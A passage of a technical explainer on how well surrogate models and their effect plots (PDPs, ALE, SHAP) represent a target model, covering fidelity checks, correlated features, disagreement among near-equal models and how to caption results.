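Suppose the network's predictions vary about as much as the real costs. The two errors on the right then have mean squares of 13% and 8% of the variance. If they were uncorrelated, the surrogate's R² on real costs would be 0.79. It is actually 0.67, so the errors tended to be in the same direction. In the worst case, R² would have been 0.59.

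With plenty of data, a linear surrogate can't predict costs better than the direct linear model, which has the smallest squared error of any linear model. If the network gave the true average cost for every combination of features, the two linear models would be identical. The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 should therefore come from mistakes in the network that the surrogate reproduced. If those mistakes explained the whole gap, a linear correction would remove them and raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. That seems too high for medical costs, so part of the gap probably comes from chance differences in the test data or a surrogate that wasn't quite the best linear fit.

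When real outcomes are available, analysts can score the surrogate against them as well as against the model's predictions. If they mainly want to understand the outcomes, they can fit a flexible surrogate directly to them, without using the model.

### Regions where the surrogate fits badly

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and then fitted a linear surrogate to imitate the network. Eshbaugh tested both models inside that income range and in the two tails.

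| Incomes | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's RMSE on real prices | Surrogate's RMSE on real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Top 10% | About 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The fidelity measured in the middle did not hold in the bottom tail. In the top tail, fidelity was as high as in the middle, but both models predicted prices much less accurately, and the surrogate became more accurate than the network it imitated.

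Both tails lay outside the training range, so the experiment tests extrapolation as well as regional fit. Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity in the bottom tail to nonlinear behaviour in the network. A narrower spread of predictions there may also have lowered R². The surrogate's RMSE on real prices was only 0.13 higher than the network's in the bottom tail, compared with 0.20 higher in the middle.

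A single score can also hide a region of poor fit inside the training range. Suppose the agent team's forest has an R² of 0.90, so its mean squared error is 10. If that error is 5 on nine-tenths of the configurations, it must be 55 on the rest, so the forest is typically wrong by about 2 points on most configurations and by more than 7 on the others. If those others are the configurations with temperatures above 0.9, the right-hand end of the temperature curve is unreliable.

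The team can find such regions by calculating RMSE separately for several bands of the plotted feature. With 100 held-out configurations, they can use about three or four bands at most. Cross-validated predictions for all 400 configurations would allow more bands.

### Combinations that the data do not contain

Suppose the agent team had raised the temperature and the step limit together instead of drawing them independently. On a scale where both run from 0 to 1, the temperature t and the step limit s never differ by more than 0.05. Here are three possible surrogates for the score:

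A = 35 + 30t

B = 35 + 30s

C = 35 + 30t − 90(t − s)²

On configurations like those in the data, A and B differ by at most 1.5 points, and A and C by about 0.2. If A is the true function and the scores also contain noise with a variance of 8, all three surrogates have a held-out R² of about 0.90. Their PDPs for temperature look nothing alike:

| Temperature | PDP of A | PDP of B | PDP of C |
|---|---|---|---|
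| 0 | 35 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.67 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 65 | 50 | 35 |

C's curve rises by 40 points and then falls by 10, although its predictions rise steadily across the configurations that were run. The fall comes from its predictions for combinations that nobody ran. For the highest temperature and the lowest step limit, C predicts a score of −25 on a benchmark where the lowest possible score is 0, and the PDP averages such predictions with the plausible ones.

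An ALE plot avoids these combinations because it moves each case only a short distance. The plot rises by about 30 points for A and C but is flat for B. Choosing between A and B requires new data, such as runs with a high temperature and a low step limit.

A marginal plot also avoids unrealistic combinations, by averaging predictions over only the cases near each value. But it would rise by about 30 points for B, even though B doesn't use temperature. Molnar and colleagues explain that conditional methods like this one describe associations in the data and can show an effect for a feature the model ignores.

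They advise checking whether features depend on each other before plotting. A correlation near zero isn't enough, because features can have a strong nonlinear dependence. They suggest scatter plots for small numbers of features, and at least one statistical measure that detects nonlinear dependence. They also recommend computing PDPs at quantiles of the feature instead of at equally spaced values, which can fall in the empty space between outliers and the rest of the data.

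Correlation between features makes PDPs less reliable for some types of model than for others. Selbæk and Hammer simulated data with eight features, added up each model's PDPs, and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on new cases. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, R² was about 0.9 for boosted trees and random forests, but 0.62 for a support vector machine and 0.54 for a neural network. Their untested explanation is that a tree ensemble's predictions stay within the range of values it learned, while smooth models can give extreme predictions far from the data, as C does.

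The earlier check for dependence, which fits a coefficient to each curve, is also more sensitive for some models than for others. When the features were independent, the improvement on new cases was close to zero, or slightly negative for forests. At a correlation of 0.85, it was 59% for the neural network but only 4% for the forest, so a forest can pass this check even when its features are strongly correlated.

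Switching from PDPs to ALE did not help much on real data. Across 13 datasets, the summed ALE curves reproduced the models with an average R² of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for PDPs. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the scores are close because ALE handles dependence better than PDPs but handles interactions worse.

Someone can also exploit untested combinations on purpose. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) show how to alter a model so that its PDPs hide discrimination while nearly all its predictions on real data stay the same. They do this with car insurance claims and with COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. Held-out R² would barely change, so it can't expose the alteration. An auditor would do better to compare the model's predictions for real people, which still show the discrimination.

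A PDP also depends on which data the analyst averages over, so it can change while the surrogate stays the same. Baniecki and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the PDP for x₁ is flat at 0.5. If x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the PDP jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as x₁ becomes positive. A curve averaged over one set of configurations may therefore be wrong for another, even if the surrogate is perfect.

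### Different curves from equally good models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. When features are independent, the earlier bound on a curve's error also limits how much those models' average curves can differ. If two surrogates each have a misfit of 4, the error in each temperature curve has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the difference between the curves has a standard deviation of at most 4 points. This limit no longer applies when features are correlated, as surrogates A and B show.

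In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) measured how much PDPs vary among models with similar error. They ran H2O, a program that trains and compares many models automatically, on 35 regression datasets. For each dataset, they kept the models with an RMSE within 5% of the best, averaged their PDPs and drew a confidence band around the average. On six datasets, only the best model qualified. On 15 of the other 29, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the band.

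The models may not have disagreed badly on all 15, because the band shows uncertainty about the average curve and so gets narrower as the number of models grows. With 21 models, a 95% band would contain a typical model's curve only about a third of the time. With two models, the band stretches from one curve to the other, so coverage is close to 100% whatever the curves look like. Cavus and colleagues found that coverage fell as the share of near-equal models rose, but the way the band is built would produce some of this pattern by itself.

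The 5% tolerance also allows a larger drop in R² when the best model fits poorly. If the best model has an R² of 0.90, a model with a 5% larger RMSE has an R² of 0.89. If the best has an R² of 0.10, the other has an R² of 0.01, so a model that explains almost none of the variance counts as near-equal.

On a dataset about forest fires, 21 of 22 models scored within 5% of the best. The best model's curve for air temperature sloped slightly down, while the average curve sloped clearly up. This may be because none of the models predicted the outcome well, which is likely when almost all of them score the same. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, only 4 of 22 models scored that close to the best, and 90% of the best model's curve for surface area lay inside a narrow band.

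Two studies from 2026 compare feature importance instead of curves. One of them, *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues), collected models of several types that performed almost equally well, including boosted trees, neural networks and single decision trees. It also examined a set containing only small decision trees, in which the importance of two features based on a defendant's number of prior offences ranged from zero to the highest in the model. Both are yes-or-no versions of the same count, so a tree can partly substitute one for the other. In the mixed set, most models gave one of these features between 25% and 60% of the top feature's importance. The small trees generally predicted worse, so differences in fit may explain some of the disagreement between the two sets.

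Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared H2O with a similar program, AutoGluon, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each dataset, they found the feature that was among the most important in the largest share of near-equal models. With AutoGluon and a small tolerance, that share was close to 100% on most datasets, but with H2O it was much lower and varied more.

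Even a share of 100% means only that the models agree on one important feature, and they may disagree about all the others. The researchers measured importance one way for all AutoGluon models but several ways for H2O models, which could explain part of the difference. They are concerned about "x-hacking", where someone picks one of several nearly equal models because they like its explanation.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on gene activity, where equally accurate models identify different genes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds that SHAP values can differ between runs even for the same prediction from the same fixed model, because common methods estimate them from random samples.

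The agent team can check its curves by fitting several types of surrogate, keeping those with similar held-out scores, and plotting their curves on the same axes. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats regions where such curves diverge as unsettled by the data. Agreement between the curves is reassuring, but the surrogates may still share an error.

### From a correct curve to a cause

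Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome and five features, then fitted a linear model with an R² of 0.943. All five coefficients were about the same size, but only two of the features caused the outcome.

A feature can predict an outcome because it is a result of that outcome. Suppose the agent team added the number of steps each run took as a feature. If the agent stops as soon as it succeeds, short runs will tend to have high scores. The new feature would raise the surrogate's R², and its PDP would show that shorter runs score better. But forcing the agent to stop early would probably lower its scores.

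The new feature would improve the surrogate's score, but it would also make the curve for the step limit less useful. A higher limit helps by letting the agent take more steps, and the PDP would miss this benefit because it would hold the number of steps fixed while varying the limit.

Testing on held-out data can't reveal confounding either. In the earlier example, the team ran all the low temperatures before a language-model update, so temperature and model version are linked in the held-out configurations just as they are in the training data. Even if temperature had no effect, the surrogate would predict the held-out scores well, and regressing those scores on the temperature curve would give a slope close to 1.

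The average outcome if someone set a feature to x is

Σ P(z) × E[Y | x, z]

where z runs over the combinations of the other features. A PDP estimates this sum if the surrogate is accurate and the other features meet a condition called the back-door criterion, a result that Xin and colleagues credit to Zhao and Hastie. In practice, the other features usually have to account for every common cause of x and the outcome, and they must not include anything that x affects. Judging whether they do requires knowledge of how the data came about.

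The agent team meets this condition for its six settings because it drew each one at random. If the forest's temperature curve is accurate, the team can read it as the average effect of changing the temperature for this agent on this benchmark, within the ranges tested.

The essay-marking study is different, even though the researchers can run its target model whenever they like. Essays with longer sentences may also contain better arguments. These affect DeBERTa's score, but the forest's 61 features might not capture them. The forest's curve for sentence length would then include marks that DeBERTa gave for the arguments, and a fidelity of 0.95 would not rule this out. To test the effect directly, the researchers could change the sentence lengths in a sample of essays, keep the content as similar as possible, and run DeBERTa on both versions.

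## Which of several disagreeing explanations should be relied on?

Most people who use explanation methods choose between conflicting results by habit or intuition. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models' predictions in their jobs. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often find that the results conflict. The results may differ in their top features, the order of those features, or whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

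In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions and asked which one they would rely on when the two conflicted. About a third of the answers favoured a method because of its theory or because it was newer. Another third favoured the explanation that matched the participant's intuition, and 23% favoured LIME or SHAP as the usual choice for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two would measure something like fidelity.

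Intuition is a poor guide because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal unexpected behaviour. One participant noted that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on age and race, rejecting that explanation as implausible would hide the problem.

Effect plots can conflict because different surrogates learned different things, or because different plotting methods summarise the same surrogate differently. Held-out error helps to choose between surrogates by showing which one imitates the target better, but it can't help to choose between a PDP and an ALE plot of the same forest, because both plots share that forest's R².

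### Choosing between surrogates

Before interpreting their forest, Hemenway and Wolfe compared it with three simpler surrogates. Each condensed the 61 features into a few summary scores and used those in a linear regression. The table shows the range of R² across the six essay markers.

| How the features entered the surrogate | Surrogate | R² | Essays used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of six groups chosen from theory | Linear regression | 0.33–0.57 | Same as for fitting |
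| Averages of 3 to 10 clusters of correlated features | Linear regression | 0.26–0.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Up to eight factors from a factor analysis | Linear regression | 0.43–0.86 | Same as for fitting |
| All 61 features separately | Random forest | 0.81–0.95 | Held out |

Scoring the other three on the essays used to fit them favours them over the forest. The researchers also chose the number of clusters partly using the same R², which adds a little bias in the same direction. The forest still had the highest R² for every marker, so these biases can't explain its lead. If the bias had favoured the forest, the comparison would have been worthless, since a forest can reach a training R² of about 0.85 on pure noise.

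The bias is also tiny here. A linear regression with 10 predictors and about 12,700 essays has an R² only about 0.001 higher on its training data than on new data. With 300 configurations and an R² of 0.5, the gap would be about 0.03, which could easily change which of two similar surrogates ranks higher.

The study doesn't show that the forest's complexity was necessary. As Hemenway and Wolfe point out, the forest may have won because it can fit curves and interactions, or because the other three lost information when they condensed the features. A linear regression on all 61 features would have helped separate these explanations. If it had matched the forest, it would have been the better surrogate to interpret, because an analyst can read its effects directly.

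Their results also show that choosing by intuition could have led to the wrong explanation. For the markers trained on Conventions (grammar and mechanics), features that matched the scoring rubric accounted for only 12% to 18% of the total importance of the forest's top 15 features. The most important feature measured how well the essay hangs together. A teacher might have preferred an explanation with more grammar in it, but the forest was the most faithful surrogate available. The mismatch could mean that DeBERTa scores essays on the wrong things, that the grammar features were too crude, or that the researcher who matched features to the rubric missed some connections.

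The choice is harder when there are many surrogates and little data. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* fitted 16 surrogates to the segregation simulator. The researchers ran the simulator five times at each of 200 configurations, then trained the surrogates on 50 of them and tested on the other 150. One of the two outputs was sparsity, which is high when residents are surrounded by many empty cells or unlike neighbours.

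The surrogates' SHAP values fell into the two groups mentioned earlier. One group concentrated importance on a single feature for each output, such as population density for sparsity, while the other spread it over more features, including map size.

| Importance | Surrogates, with RMSE for sparsity | Average RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | TabPFN (a pretrained neural network for tables) 4.31, quadratic polynomial 6.35, random forest 6.86, radial basis functions 8.17, Gaussian process 8.22, linear regression 8.56 | 7.1 |
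| Spread out | Polynomial chaos 7.84, decision tree 8.34, boosted trees 9.21, two neural networks 9.87 and 10.93, inverse distance weighting 10.57, an ensemble of simple local models 11.03, support vector machine 11.53, splines 11.60, nearest neighbours 11.75 | 10.3 |

The errors favour the concentrated explanation. All six surrogates that gave it were among the eight with the lowest errors, and plots of the simulator's own runs also pointed to density as the main influence on sparsity. The spread-out pattern in some of the weaker surrogates plausibly comes from how they make predictions. A nearest-neighbours surrogate predicts from the training cases closest across all the features, so every feature affects which cases it uses, even one that has no effect in the simulator.

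RMSE has no built-in baseline, so it doesn't show whether the weakest surrogates predicted better than the mean. The nearest-neighbours surrogate's squared error was 7.4 times TabPFN's, so it beat the mean only if TabPFN's R² was above about 0.87. Small differences in RMSE are also hard to interpret without uncertainty intervals. The Gaussian process had an RMSE of 8.22 and the decision tree 8.34, which is no reason to prefer the Gaussian process, even though their explanations fall into different groups.

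### Does agreement show that an explanation is right?

The segregation study also tested whether surrogates with similar predictions have similar explanations. For each of the 120 pairs, the researchers measured how similar the two surrogates' predictions were and how similar their SHAP values were. The correlation between these two similarities was about 0.85, but it ranged from 0.27 to 0.92 with other measures of similarity. The researchers concluded that if several diverse surrogates agree in both predictions and explanations, they are very unlikely to share the same artefact.

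The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. SHAP values add up to the prediction, so surrogates with similar predictions must have SHAP values with similar totals, which automatically produces some of the correlation. The correlation is also based on comparisons among the surrogates, not with the simulator. Surrogates with spread-out importance agreed well among themselves and outnumbered the others ten to six, so a majority vote would have chosen their explanation, which had the larger average error.

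There is some direct evidence that agreement between models goes with more accurate explanations. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations with the known process that generated the data, and found that they were closer to the true effects on datasets where equally accurate models agreed more. But this is a correlation across datasets, and a dataset with a strong, simple pattern would produce both agreement and accurate explanations. It also doesn't show how often an explanation is wrong when all the models agree on it. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* goes further, treating a curve that is consistent across all near-equal models as strong evidence of a real effect.

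Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are of the same type. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that a majority vote among classifiers is wrong only where at least half of them share an error. Errors that differ between models do little harm, but linear models fitted to a curved boundary all make the same mistake and can form a majority. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features. The figure rose to 87.6% when one model was linear and the other used trees. If the type of model affects the explanation this much, five forests may agree simply because they are all forests.

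Even different types of model can share an error if it comes from the data. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that models may all rely on a constant background noise, which would then look like a robust feature. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies satellite images of floods, says that strong disagreement between explanations is a good reason for more checks, but that explanations can agree strongly and still be wrong.

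Held-out scores allow a more direct test. Let MSE₁ and MSE₂ be two surrogates' mean squared errors, and let D be the average squared difference between their predictions. If the team has repeated runs from which to estimate the noise variance, it can calculate

shared error = (MSE₁ + MSE₂ − D)/2 − noise variance

The shared error is the average product of the two surrogates' errors, after removing the noise. Suppose two surrogates of the steady agent both have a mean squared error of 70. The noise variance is 20, so each has a misfit of 50. If D is 100, the shared error is 0, and the surrogates are wrong in unrelated ways. If D is 20, the shared error is 40, and the surrogates agree closely mostly because they make the same mistakes.

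The calculation covers the whole prediction, so it doesn't show which curve contains the shared mistake. The earlier regression of held-out scores on a curve's heights can test one curve at a time.

### Choosing between plotting methods

Before choosing between two plots of the same surrogate, the analyst needs to check that they measure the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes first checking that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then comparing how they treat absent features and what baseline they use. The last step is to check each result against a more accurate calculation with more samples. A remaining difference counts as a real disagreement only if the methods match on all these points and each result agrees with its more accurate calculation.

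Many conflicts disappear at this stage. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes them to interactions and correlated features, and reduces them by splitting the data into regions where both matter less. If a higher temperature helps the agent only when the step limit is high, the team could draw separate plots for high and low step limits. Different methods should then agree better within each plot than they did in one plot averaged over both.

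When a choice remains, Selbæk and Hammer suggest testing whether the plots reproduce the model's predictions. For each held-out case, they read the height of every feature's curve relative to that curve's average, then add these heights to the model's average prediction. If the forest's average prediction is 50, and a configuration's heights are +3 for temperature, +6 for the step limit and −2 for the other settings together, the sum is 57. If the forest predicts 59, the plots are off by 2 points. The score is the R² of these sums against the model's predictions.

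SHAP and LIME give values for single cases, so the researchers first turned them into curves by averaging the values within 20 bins of each feature. They tested all the methods on 13 real datasets with four types of model. The table shows the average scores, followed by two variations. In one, the researchers shuffled each curve's heights among the feature's values. In the other, they multiplied each curve by a coefficient fitted to the training data.

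| Method | Original curves | Shuffled curves | Rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling a curve keeps its heights but attaches them to the wrong feature values. The shuffled curves scored below zero, meaning they predicted worse than the model's average would, so the test depends on what the plots contain. The binning doesn't explain SHAP's lead. When the researchers binned the model's own predictions in the same way, without any explanation method, and rescaled the curves, the score was 0.781, lower than for SHAP, ALE or PDPs.

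SHAP beat PDPs on 12 of the 13 datasets, by 0.096 on average. But rescaling reduces that lead to 0.018, which suggests that SHAP's advantage is mostly in the size of the effects, not their shape. An analyst who only wants to know where a curve rises and falls has less reason to prefer SHAP than one who wants to read off the effect in points.

The ranking reverses when features are independent. On five simulated designs of this kind, SHAP scored lower than PDPs every time, although only by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that no other set of one-feature curves can reproduce the model with a smaller squared error than PDPs in this case. The agent team drew its settings independently, so PDPs are the natural choice.

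When features are correlated, a set of curves can score highly even if individual curves are wrong, because their errors can cancel out when the curves are added together. In the earlier example where temperature t and step limit s rise together, surrogate B predicts 35 + 30s and ignores temperature. Suppose an explanation instead shows curves for 15t and 15s. Because t and s never differ by more than 0.05, the sum of these curves and the constant 35 is never more than 0.75 points from B's prediction, so the score would be almost perfect. Yet the temperature curve would rise by 15 points, even though B does not use temperature.

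The averages may also understate how badly PDPs can fail. The researchers left out one real dataset because the PDPs of a support vector machine reproduced it so poorly that this result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that the omission removed evidence for their argument that dependence can ruin PDPs.

### Scoring the plots against the real outcome

The same sums can also predict the real outcome. Let y be an agent's actual score, g the forest's prediction and h the sum of the curves. Then

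y − h = (y − g) + (g − h)

The first bracket is the forest's error, including noise, and the second is what the plots lose from the forest. Scoring h against y therefore tests both links at once. If the two errors are uncorrelated and the forest's predictions are neither too spread out nor too narrow, the scores multiply:

R² of the curves against the outcome = R² of the forest against the outcome × R² of the curves against the forest

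If a forest predicts held-out data with an R² of 0.60 and the curves reproduce the forest's predictions with an R² of 0.95, the curves should predict the data with an R² of about 0.57, the product of the two. If the curves reproduce only half the forest's variation, their R² on the data should be about 0.30. A low R² on the data could come from a poor forest or from curves that reproduce it poorly, so the team needs to calculate all three scores. If the curves' R² on the data is higher than the product, the curves have probably left out some of the forest's mistakes, such as interactions it learned from noise.

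Selbæk and Hammer used AUC for this comparison, which applies only to their eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The original models had an average AUC of 0.917. The summed curves scored 0.895 for SHAP, 0.890 for PDPs, 0.870 for ALE and 0.845 for LIME. An additive model, which learns one curve per feature directly from the outcomes, scored 0.900.

The additive model's score is a strong reason to try a simple model. An additive model's curves are the whole model, so plotting them loses nothing. Fitting a complicated model and then summarising it with one-feature curves gave no better predictions on these datasets. A complicated surrogate is still useful for finding interactions, but the analyst needs plots that can show them. If the target is another model's output, the analyst can make the same comparison by fitting an additive model to those outputs.

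Some established measures of explanation quality are a poor substitute for these tests. Selbæk and Hammer tested six measures on pairs of intact and damaged explanations, and counted how often each measure rated the intact one better. Their own score did so 97% of the time, and a measure of whether predictions change as the explanation implies did so 98% of the time. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few features did so only about a third of the time, because adding noise to the curves often made one feature stand out. Another measure, infidelity, usually rated the intact explanation better when the damage was added noise, but rated shuffled curves better than the originals in 65% of comparisons. The few practitioners who would use a metric could therefore choose the worse explanation.

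### No method is best everywhere

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight methods for explaining single predictions, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all fit a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one case. The methods differ in which variations of the case they consider, which the paper calls the neighbourhood, and in how they measure error.

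They prove that no explanation can be faithful in every neighbourhood unless the original model is simple enough for the explanation to match exactly. For example, suppose a model predicts x² for x between −1 and 1. The line 2x − 1 is an excellent approximation near x = 1, but at x = −1 it gives −3 when the model predicts 1. The best single line for the whole range is flat at 0.5, and it is still wrong by 0.5 at x = 0 and at both ends. So any line that fits well in one place must be wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere else.

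The proof works by finding an input where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood that contains it. Nobody may care about that input, so the theorem doesn't make all methods equally good in practice, but the analyst does have to choose the neighbourhood before asking which method is best. If the agent team wants to know what happens on average across the whole range of temperatures, a PDP is suitable. If it plans to raise the temperature of one working configuration from 0.6 to 0.7, it needs an explanation that is accurate near that configuration, such as the configuration's ICE curve.

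Han and colleagues also propose a basic requirement for choosing a method. If the original model is linear, a method that fits linear explanations should be able to recover it exactly. Garreau and von Luxburg's result for linear targets shows that LIME with its default bins can fail this requirement. A method that passes may still be inaccurate on a more complicated model, but there is no obvious reason to trust a method on a forest if it fails on a linear model.

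### The luck of the winner

The more surrogates the agent team compares, the more luck tends to inflate the highest score. Suppose 16 surrogates all have a population R² of 0.30, so choosing the one with the highest held-out score means choosing an explanation by chance. If the team scores each on 100 held-out configurations, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08. The highest would average about 0.44 if the estimates were independent. Estimates from the same configurations are usually strongly correlated, however, and with a correlation of 0.8 the highest would average about 0.36.

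Sharing the same test cases also has an advantage, because it makes differences between surrogates easier to measure. For each configuration, the team subtracts one surrogate's squared error from the other's:

dᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷ₁ᵢ)² − (yᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ)²

The average difference between two surrogates' squared errors on the same n held-out configurations has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. Suppose cross-validation on 300 configurations gives the surrogates mean squared errors of 70 and 64, or R² values of 0.30 and 0.36. If their errors are roughly normal with a correlation of 0.95, the paired difference in R² is 0.06, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.11. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of about −0.09 to 0.21, which includes zero and so doesn't show which surrogate fits better. Pairing narrows the interval because an unusually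 lucky run raises both surrogates' errors by similar amounts.

The interval must be calculated from independent cases. Selbæk and Hammer had 1,040 combinations of dataset, model type and split, but results from the same dataset share most of their rows, so they averaged them to one difference per dataset and based their tests on those 13 values. They also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers make several comparisons. If the agent team has repeated runs, it should likewise average the differences within each configuration. Even then, an interval from cross-validation is only approximate.

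### A procedure for choosing

The agent team could put these checks in the following order.

1. Before drawing any plots, decide what question they should answer and which surrogates to compare. Include an additive model and at least two different types of flexible model. Simple candidates can do surprisingly well: with only 50 training configurations, the quadratic polynomial had the second-lowest error of the 16 surrogates in the segregation study.

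2. Compare all the candidates by cross-validation on the 300 training configurations, using the same folds for each and keeping related runs together. Leave the 100 held-out scores untouched.

3. Calculate the paired difference between the best candidate and each of the others, with an interval. Decide in advance how large a difference matters, such as 0.02 in R², and drop a candidate only if its whole interval lies beyond that limit. A wide interval means that the data can't separate the candidates, not that they are equally good.

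4. If a simpler model remains, use it for the main plot. Keep the other near-equals as a check, because a straight line may have survived only for lack of data.

5. Choose the plotting method to suit the question and the features. For independent settings, use PDPs and check how well their sum reproduces the surrogate. If the sum does badly, add plots that show interactions.

6. Score the chosen surrogate and its summed curves once on the 100 held-out configurations. If the result is disappointing, going back to pick another candidate would make these scores part of the selection, and the team would need new configurations for a fair test.

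7. Claim only what the near-equal surrogates have in common. In *Performance is not enough* (2023), four models with the same test R² of 0.729 agree that one feature has a strong effect but not that the effect is a straight line, so only the strong effect is a shared finding. An average curve, like the one that Cavus and colleagues draw, can hide such disagreements, since a rising curve and a falling one can average to a flat line that neither model supports.

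8. If the remaining disagreement affects a decision, run the agent where the surrogates' predictions differ most. For the earlier surrogates A and B, that means the highest temperature with the lowest step limit, where A predicts 65 and B predicts 35. The noise there had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a few runs would be enough to reject at least one of them.

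## How should an effect plot be reported and worded at different levels of fit?

Readers often see an effect plot on a slide or in a summary, without the methods section, so its caption has to state how well the surrogate fits and where it had training data.

### What belongs in the caption

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Held-out R², with its interval and the number of held-out cases | Readers take 0.30 as exact, when 100 cases allow anything from 0.15 to 0.45 |
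| Unit of splitting, such as run, configuration or region | A surrogate that memorised configurations looks like one that learned the settings |
| Noise ceiling, if known | Readers can't tell noise from misfit |
| Number of surrogates tried, and how the team chose one | A lucky winner looks like a good fit |
| Density of data along the axis | The curve looks equally reliable everywhere |

Data density is the easiest item to forget, because a curve looks just as smooth where there are no cases as where there are many. In the aircraft study in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, the SHAP plot associated two of 17 electrical architectures, numbers 10 and 15, with low fuel mass. But the surrogate's own uncertainty estimates were notably high for five architectures, including these two. The researchers attribute this to too few examples in the 300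 training designs, and recommend running more designs of these types. Anyone who saw only the SHAP plot would take the two architectures as the best options. A count beside each category would show readers how few cases it has, and on a continuous axis the analyst can draw a small tick for every case.

According to the same study, analysts should also report the background data for a SHAP plot, because the choice of data changes the SHAP values. The background data are the cases that the method averages over when it treats a feature as absent.

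Here is a caption for the temperature curve, with invented results for the noisy version of the agent:

> The curve shows the average benchmark score that a random forest predicts at each temperature, with the other five settings taken from the 300 training configurations. On 100 other configurations, each run once, the forest had an R² of 0.30 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.45). Its typical error was 8.4 points, and the scores had a standard deviation of 10. Based on repeated runs, noise limits the achievable R² to about 0.35. The team compared four types of surrogate on the training configurations and chose the forest before scoring it on the others. Regressing the held-out scores on this curve gave a slope of 0.9 (95% interval 0.25 to 1.55). A slope near 1 supports the size of the effect shown, and a slope near 0 suggests that the effect is an artefact. Ticks mark the training configurations.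 The vertical axis covers 20 points.

If there is room for only one line, it could read: "Random forest's average prediction; held-out R² 0.30 (0.15 to 0.45), noise ceiling about 0.35." The rest can go in the text.

### Fixed cut-offs

There is no agreed minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.7, for interpreting effect plots, but two fields that routinely use surrogates have their own minimums.

In computer experiments, researchers call held-out R² the predictivity coefficient. Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2008), in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel*, note that people often regard a surrogate below 0.7 as a poor approximation of the simulator. They also tested how well a surrogate must fit to give reliable intervals for Sobol' indices. They fitted Gaussian processes, which provide uncertainty estimates, to test functions with known indices, and calculated a 90% interval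 for each index. For features with large indices, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time once the predictivity coefficient passed roughly 0.8. Marrel and colleagues judged the intervals still useful above 0.6.

This is evidence for a threshold, but only for strong features. When a feature's true index was close to zero, the method overestimated it regardless of the surrogate's score, so no threshold would have prevented the error.

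Two surrogates can both pass a held-out fit check and still disagree. In a practical case from the same paper, the researchers ran a simulator of radioactive strontium moving through groundwater 300 times. A Gaussian process reached a cross-validated score of 0.92 and boosted trees reached 0.83, but the Sobol' indices from the boosted trees fell outside the Gaussian process's 90% intervals.

Other researchers choose the minimum score based on how they will use the surrogate. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) mentions the customary 0.7 but requires 0.95 for its surrogate of a nuclear reactor simulator. The surrogate replaces the simulator while an algorithm searches for plausible values of unknown physical parameters, so the surrogate's errors can carry over into those values. A surrogate's typical error is 55% of the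 output's standard deviation at a score of 0.7 and 22% at 0.95.

A strict cut-off also needs a precise score. Iooss, Boussouf and colleagues (2010), in *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes*, say that in industry a surrogate scoring 0.6 is unacceptable and one scoring 0.8 is good. But when they tested a surrogate with a score of 0.83 on random sets of 50 new points, 90% of the estimates ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. For a reactor simulator with 53 inputs, their surrogate scored 0.66 on 1,000 new runs. By the earlier formula for the standard error, that surrogate would score above 0.7 in about 30% of tests on 50 runs. Iooss and colleagues found that small random test sets were even less reliable for this simulator, and got better estimates by placing test points in the gaps between training points.

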